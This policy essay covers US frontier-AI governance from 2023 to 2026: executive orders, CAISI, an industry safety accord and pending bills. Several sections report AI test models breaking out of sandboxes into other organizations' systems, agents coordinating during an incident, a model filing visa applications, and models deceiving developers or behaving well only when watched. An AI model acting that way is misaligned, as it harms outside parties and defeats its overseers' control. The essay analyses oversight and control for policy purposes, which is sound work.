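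A computing threshold is easy to apply, because a company knows before training begins roughly how much computing it will use. But it measures danger poorly, because as training methods improve, a later model can do the same things with less computing and stay under the limit. In October 2023, no model was publicly known to have crossed the threshold.

The order also gave Commerce no power to act on what it learned. If a company reported that its new model gave useful advice on making a pathogen, officials could ask the company to delay the release, but the order did not let them stop it.

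Critics argued that Biden had stretched a law written for wartime factories to cover software. Supporters answered that models with military uses are part of the country's industrial base. No court settled the question. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts.

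### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested the abilities of a version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 in biology, hacking and software development. The two institutes published their results, but the companies could have released the models whatever the testers found.

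In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the testing and the voluntary agreements, so it still depends on companies' cooperation. Lutnick directed it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. In July, the AI Action Plan gave it more evaluation work.

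In May 2026, NIST announced that the government would evaluate cutting-edge models before the public could use them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the White House's earlier hands-off policy. But a month later, Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in a new testing program, and his order did not mention NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the Commerce Department declined to answer questions about this.

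The NSA knows more about hacking than any other federal agency and can handle secret test results. But CAISI can publish its findings, and it covers biology and chemistry as well as computer security. The order requires officials to consult NIST's director, so CAISI may still contribute.

### Thirty days with a model

The order followed Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of a model called Mythos. A preview version found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but attackers can also use it to break in before the fixes are done.

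According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory. A later draft made the review voluntary and allowed 90 days for it. The final version allows 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico described this change as a victory for the industry.

The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It describes a process with four steps:

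1. The government develops classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

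Suppose a company finishes a covered model on October 1. Officials could examine it for 30 days, through October 30. On October 31, selected banks and power companies could start using it to look for flaws in their own systems. The public would get it later, perhaps considerably later, on a date the order doesn't set. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the review in their release schedules and saw some continuity with the 2023 commitments.

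The review has a narrow purpose. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), the policy centers on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety concerns. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking might never become a covered model.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" but thought the program would matter in practice, pointing to the classified tests and the review period as significant new mechanisms.

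### A framework the public can't read

Officials had 60 days to design the program. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed the framework at the White House and agreed to it.

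The White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public would not learn which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. A startup that wasn't at the meeting may not know whether its next model is supposed to go through the review.

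Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its tests, a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack the agency worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can dispute it, which would help an attacker very little.

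### Models that reached outside systems

Before releasing a model, developers test it in an environment that is supposed to be separate from real computer systems. They might ask it to break into an imaginary company's network to find out how dangerous it would be if a criminal used it. In 2026, companies disclosed several incidents in which this separation failed.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their intended limits. Fortune reported that one OpenAI incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later described how several AI agents had coordinated during the incident.

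On September 29, the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) called the incidents the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

The incidents exposed a gap in the June order. The government's 30 days begin when a company is preparing to share a finished model, but these models caused trouble while their developers were still testing them. A review shortly before release would have come too late for the owners of the outside systems, who had not agreed to take part in any test. Preventing such incidents and noticing them quickly both depend on what the developer does inside the company.

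### The accord's four layers

Trump and six company leaders signed the accord on September 29, 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, are not among the six.

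The text, about a page long, calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino summarized. The right-hand column applies them to a test model that gets onto the internet.

| Layer | What the accord calls for | What it could mean in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering systems in unintended ways | Software detects the connection and cuts it off |
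| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Staff stage an escape attempt to find out whether the alarm goes off |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outsiders repeat the exercise and read records of past incidents |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes problems | Directors ask why an alarm failed in June and still didn't work in August |

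The layers resemble the system in banks, where validators challenge a model's builders and internal auditors check the validators. They also address the risk that executives will ignore a warning from their own safety staff. An outside auditor may repeat the warning to directors, who can dismiss those executives. This works only if the auditor sees the warning and the directors are willing to delay a profitable product.

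The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced a task force to follow up. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help lead it. Trump also expected it to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

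The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. It has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI, which would end on February 12, 2027. It asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
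- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, described how the leaders divided the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who leads the Office of Personnel Management, are the other vice chairs.

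The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". But the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, and the leaders did not say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

The accord itself contained no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the force, the White House published a schedule that all six companies had accepted, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

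| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

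The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting. The minimum standards are internal, so they could differ among the six companies.

### What the accord leaves out

The deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies acted on time, but not whether they did enough. Four things that would help in judging that are missing.

There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31 and not receive the first report until 2028. Meanwhile, it might release several new models that nobody outside the company has examined.

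The White House schedule doesn't specify what an auditor must test, how much access it must have or what counts as a failure. One auditor might spend months examining a company's incident logs while another interviews managers for a week, and both could report that the controls work. The company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, which risks a conflict of interest.

**Penalties.** Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline or drops out. The administration could criticize it publicly or withhold contracts, but the accord doesn't commit it to either.

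**Power to stop a release.** If an auditor finds that a company can't control its newest model, the auditor reports this to the board committee. The accord doesn't give the auditor or the government the authority to keep the model off the market. The company's board generally has that authority, but the accord doesn't specify when the board must use it.

The Federal Trade Commission might be able to fill part of the gap by bringing a deception case against a company that advertises an independent audit it never had. Investors can also sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares. But both remedies depend on a false statement, so a company that honestly announced it had abandoned its audit would probably be safe from them.

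The commission was already investigating AI safety by October, but *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (Gold, 2026) reported questions about how deep the inquiry would go, given the administration's light-touch approach to regulation. Ferguson's two jobs make the outcome harder to predict, because he knows exactly what the companies promised, but punishing one would also reflect badly on a program he helps lead.

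### Do companies need permission in practice?

Some observers think the system is much stronger in practice than its voluntary wording suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 4 article in the newsletter Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize "the Trump administration's current approach". The article makes this remark in passing and gives no evidence for it.

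The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues in detail for the claim in its title. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but its main evidence is easy to check. On June 12, ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both.

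Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, including some foreigners inside the United States. A developer can't easily confirm the nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot, which may explain why controls on foreign access ended access for Americans too. Unlike the June order, export rules are binding, and violators can face heavy fines or prison.

Two weeks later, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model. The company wrote that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, twelve days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

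| Feature of a licensing system | The June order | What happened that summer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must submit models | No | OpenAI showed officials its model before launch |
| The government can refuse a release | No | Commerce restricted Anthropic's models under a different law |
| Developers know the criteria | Classified tests; results shared "as appropriate" | The administration kept its framework private |
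| The government must decide by a fixed date | Up to 30 days of access, but no deadline for a decision | OpenAI waited 12 days |
| A company can appeal a refusal | No procedure | None made public |

The order's ban on licensing is also narrow. It states only that the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorize licensing, so it leaves export controls and other powers unchanged.

Transformer's description is wrong about the rules but partly right about the pressure. No order requires a company to get approval, and a company that released a model against officials' wishes would not break the June order. But it would know that the government had already taken two of a competitor's models away from the public and that the Pentagon had excluded the same competitor from its systems, which makes a request hard to refuse. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported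 in May, before the order, that leading laboratories were already cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

The evidence for an approval system predates the August framework and covers only a few models with strong hacking abilities, from two companies. It doesn't show that every frontier model now needs government consent, or that officials would hold back a model for reasons unrelated to security.

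An informal system has disadvantages that an open licensing law could avoid. The Center for American Progress objects to one president holding the power to restrict models without published rules or clear review by courts. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it describes a hypothetical administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and denies it to the Democrats. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objected to the government's role in choosing partners, according to Tom's Hardware.

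### Should the companies police themselves?

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and compared the accord to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation "are not in conflict", because companies earn trust through safety.

There are practical arguments for this approach. Developers know their models best and can change a control within hours of finding a flaw, while an agency may need a year to amend a regulation. Standards for testing frontier models are not yet settled, so a law written now could require the wrong tests for a long time. The accord produced audit dates for six companies in about ten weeks, while Congress has not passed a comparable requirement in years of debate. Companies also have an interest in safety because customers may leave after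 a serious incident.

That interest may not be strong enough. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The same prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". With that much money at stake, a safety team that recommends a three-month delay is asking its employer to give up a lot. If the model then harms outsiders, the company may pay for only part of the damage. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety, which suggests that executives also feel the conflict.

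After the June order, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, criticized the reliance on voluntary measures, saying that no independent auditors verified the companies' safety claims and that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The accord may soon bring independent verification to its signatories, but it does not give any federal agency that authority. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, welcomed the June order but wanted Congress to make the review mandatory because it expected large companies to cut corners, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

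Even one of the signatories wanted more. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the accord only "a start".

Self-policing also covers only the companies that choose to take part. If the six signatories spend more on safety and a seventh developer doesn't, the seventh can release its models sooner and take their customers. That gives the six a reason to want a law that binds everyone, or to lower their own standards.

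### May competitors agree on safety rules?

Competitors can reduce that pressure by making the same promises, but antitrust law limits what they may agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the accord calls for six companies, several of them direct competitors, to meet regularly and set standards.

Whether an agreement among the companies is legal depends largely on its content. A common test for whether a model can escape from its test environment gives customers better information and lets each company still decide when to release its products. Courts usually accept standards of that kind. An agreement that no company will release a stronger model before June limits what customers can buy, and a court might find it illegal even if the companies had good intentions.

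In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred members of a society of professional engineers from competing on price. The society feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and that only Congress can make that exception.

Government involvement gives the companies only limited protection from antitrust claims. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had worked together to raise gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about the plan and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so a case from the commission over the accord seems unlikely while he holds both posts. But he doesn't decide whether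 the Justice Department or the states sue, and private customers can sue for three times their losses.

The commitments published so far look fairly safe under antitrust law. Each company hires its own auditor and writes its own internal standards, and the schedule doesn't cover prices or release dates. The antitrust risk would grow if the companies used their regular meetings to discuss how fast each should develop its next model, which is what many people worried about AI most want them to discuss.

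The government has a legal way to permit such talks. The Defense Production Act, which Biden invoked to require reports from developers, also allows officials to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense. Participants who follow the act's procedure get a defense against antitrust claims. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that an agreement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The administration has not publicly said that it used the procedure for the accord.

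## What would the bills now before Congress add, and what would happen to state laws?

The White House accord depends on six companies keeping their promises. Several states have imposed legal duties on the same companies, and Congress has argued since 2025 about whether to let them. The first proposal would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal rule. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have frozen some state laws for three years in exchange for federal audits. The three main proposals of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force, but none had become law by early December.

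### From a moratorium to an executive order

Congress can preempt, or displace, state laws to different degrees. Suppose it requires a yearly safety audit of each frontier model. California could still demand two audits a year if the federal requirement is only a "floor", but not if it is also a "ceiling". A moratorium goes further because it can stop states from acting even where no federal requirement exists.

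In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since the deal had already collapsed and even Cruz voted for removal.

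In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The defense act that became law in December did not include that language.

President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an order of December 11, 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

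The order does not displace any state law by itself, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue, for instance, that the law unlawfully burdens interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

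The order's results have been modest so far. The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, and in April it joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one in May, but its legislators had wanted to revise it long before the order. The White House sent Congress its recommendations in March, which called for broad preemption and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

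State laws on frontier models have survived and grown in number. New York's governor signed one later in the same month as Trump's order. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treated SB 53 as a working law and examined how California should carry it out.

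### Audits in exchange for a freeze

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had criticized voluntary reviews, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a compromise. The 269-page discussion draft had three sponsors from each party. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

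Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that, in return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. The freeze would have covered how companies build models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. New York, for example, could not have required a developer to publish a safety framework, but could have penalized a landlord for using a biased screening model to reject tenants.

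The federal duties were broader than the state ones in some respects and narrower in others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. A test model that entered another company's network without damaging anything might therefore have triggered a federal report. The comparison also found that the draft, unlike the state laws, left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Developers might therefore not have had to report a model that behaved well only while they were watching.

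House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Gizmodo reported that Obernolte had said the sponsors wanted comments to improve the text before introducing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) confirms that they never introduced it.

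Instead, the same six members introduced a shorter bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would have preempted new state duties only on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would have kept authority over matters such as consumer protection and the safety of minors, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

The three subjects overlap heavily with the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the July bill could have displaced much of those laws while sparing many state rules unrelated to frontier safety. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

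### One national rule or fifty state rules?

One argument for a national rule is that the same AI model usually serves customers in every state, and a developer can't easily train a separate version for Illinois. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both bills, wanted uniform safety standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A national rule is also fairer to voters in other states. If California's legislature effectively decides how companies build a model that people use in Ohio, Ohioans have no vote on it.

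The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on what the states require. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows 72 hours. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline and filing two reports. It would have a much bigger problem if one state required it to delete training data that another required it to keep. So far, the three state frontier laws are similar enough that companies are more likely to face overlapping requirements than contradictory ones.

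Supporters of state laws point to Congress's record. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A state can also try a rule on a small scale and give Congress evidence about whether it works. For instance, California's incident reports could help federal officials decide which events developers should have to report.

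On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders asking for strong minimum federal standards that would preserve states' right to go further. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition warned Congress not to trade "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

A good federal law would justify preempting some state laws, because consistent national audits could protect more people than three state reporting systems. But if a freeze on state laws began the day a bill passed and the federal audits began 18 months later, developers would have fewer duties during those 18 months than they have now. Congress could avoid that gap by letting each state rule lapse only when the federal rule replacing it takes effect.

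### The three proposals of late 2026

By December, the leading proposals had dropped the bargain. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act as part of a package of AI bills. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

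All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table mostly follows a comparison that Hashim and colleagues published on December 4. A dash marks a point it does not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
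| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Government tests first and can block the release |
| Check before internal use | — | — | Government tests first |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | — | Yes |
| Power to halt | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue emergency orders |
| Liability | — | — | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
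| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start | — | — | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| Position in early December 2026 | Summary released November 19; July version still in committee | Introduced December 3 | Not yet introduced |

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, uses it internally from April to write software, and plans to sell it in June. Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test the model before the company's staff started using it in April. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need approval before the June release. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess the company, but the company would have no binding federal safety standard to meet. It could release the model in June unless the government used its power to block the release.

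The check before internal use could matter a great deal, because the 2026 incidents happened while developers were still testing their models. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators might have caught some of those problems, but only if they had tested the models before the experiments that went wrong.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. In an ordinary negligence case, a hospital that spent $3 million restoring its records after a model under test broke into its network would generally have to prove that the developer had been careless. That is difficult if even the developer can't explain what the model did. The draft would give developers more reason to prevent unintended actions, but they might also cancel some useful security tests, because a test that exposes a dangerous ability could lead to a lawsuit.

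### Which companies and which dangers?

Trahan's July bill shows how Congress might limit the burden. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the main threshold in President Biden's revoked order, according to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Duties then increased with the size of the developer:

- **Any developer of a frontier model** had to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
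- **A large developer**, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to register with the government, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit.
- **A very large developer** had to submit to continuing assessment by licensed verification organizations.

A startup that adapts an existing model for dentists would fall outside all three tiers. Training a model large enough for even the lowest tier is expensive. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million if a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the July bill, said it covered only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models, not startups, according to Capitol Releases.

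The computing threshold would become less accurate over time, as Biden's would have. Cheaper chips will also let smaller companies afford 10^26 operations. A regulator could adjust the threshold or add a test of what a model can do. Either would be better than exempting a small company whose model gives good instructions for making a virus.

The July bill also dealt only with very large harms. The text, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Great American AI Act had no "single incident" condition, according to FPF. Under the July wording, if a model helped criminals commit a hundred unconnected thefts of $20 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft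 would meet the threshold.

That focus leaves out most of the people whose cases depend on agencies' rules. The fraud model in the roofer's case is far too small to be a frontier model, and the harm from its 4,950 wrong flags is not the kind of catastrophe the bill described. The later Algorithmic Accountability Acts come closer to addressing his problem, but they wouldn't cover a federal agency either.

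### Human oversight of AI that does AI research

The most unusual part of the SAFE draft concerns AI systems that help develop their successors. Such a system might propose an experiment, write the code, run it and use the results to choose the next experiment. If the resulting model is better at research, it can build the next one faster. This process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could produce very capable models before their developers have learned to control them.

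Under the draft, CAISI could require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs it uses to develop them. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. However, the clauses don't impose a ban by themselves. Their use would depend on CAISI's director, who might use the power immediately or never.

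An oversight requirement can also limit how fast a company works. Suppose a company has AI agents running 20,000 experiments a day and 100 researchers to supervise them. A researcher who needs ten minutes to understand an experiment can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so all 100 can review 4,800. If a person had to understand each experiment before it ran, the company would have to cut its experiments by about three-quarters or hire many more researchers.

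A weaker version would let the agents work freely and require a person's approval only to start a large training run. The researchers would have time to make a real decision, but they would base it on the agents' own summary of 20,000 experiments that no researcher had read. Green found that none of the policies he surveyed defined "meaningful" human involvement. If CAISI doesn't define it either, a company could comply by having a tired researcher click "approve".

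To limit growth in capability, CAISI would need a way to measure it. It might use the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a company's best model handles tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and CAISI allows that figure to double no more than once in six months. If automated research would otherwise double it every two months, the company would have a model capable of 64-hour tasks after six months without the limit, and 16-hour tasks with it.

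But a developer can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so it would have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop when the model got close to the limit. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, is easier to check because inspectors can count chips and read usage records. It is also less precise, because a developer that finds a more efficient training method can make a much stronger model with the same chips. CAISI would probably need to limit both capabilities and inputs.

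In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this general aim "pacing" and define it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed. They wrote a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the government to support international work on the tools pacing would require. The group later grew to more than 1,300 and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat.

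The employees asked for an international effort, so their statement doesn't necessarily support limits on American companies alone. The obvious objection to such limits is that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues respond that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers copy American work, but it is less reassuring about advances they make themselves. Lifland and colleagues describe their proposals as tentative and would like domestic rules to lead to international ones.

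Congress could also start with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides supports. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models. This would give the government evidence for setting a limit, but no power to impose one. The monitoring would also support the SAFE draft, because CAISI would need much the same measurements to enforce it.

### Are the powers too weak, too strong or too late?

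The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet that request. Jacobs made a similar argument for the SAFE draft in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying "no industry gets to police itself". That contradicts what Trump had said about the accord.

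Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for independent verification, defended the July FRONTIER bill's approach. The bill would hold companies and their verifiers to one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without fixing a testing method in the statute. Verifiers could compete and improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved unreliable. The power to revoke licenses is an advantage over the accord, which doesn't specify what happens to a bad auditor. But competing verifiers may attract customers by being lenient, and the government might not discover that until after a disaster. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce their incentive to be lenient.

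Government evaluators don't have that conflict, but the government would have to recruit them, and the companies they supervise can pay far more. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of those companies later may also hesitate to criticize it. Schiff (2026) wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" were among the most promising suggestions. A bill could combine the two approaches by letting outside verifiers do routine checks while a smaller government team repeats a sample of those checks and handles classified tests.

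A power to block models can also be too strong. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could refuse approval and delay a useful medical or security product, and a hostile administration might favor companies that supported it. But officials already held back models in the summer of 2026 through export controls and informal requests. A statute with published criteria, decision deadlines and a right to go to court would restrain them more than the current arrangement does. Jacobs' office describes the SAFE draft's emergency authority as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger, and promises due process.

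The SAFE draft's slow start is a serious weakness. If it became law in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. A company that released a new model every four months would release four in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three proposals but call this delay its biggest problem.

Some delay may be unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that the evaluations and third-party audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Any of the three bills would face the same problem, since AI auditors still lack settled criteria. Congress could reduce the wait by starting each duty when it becomes practical. A company can report a break-in or preserve its logs within weeks, but a reliable test for deception might take years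 to develop.

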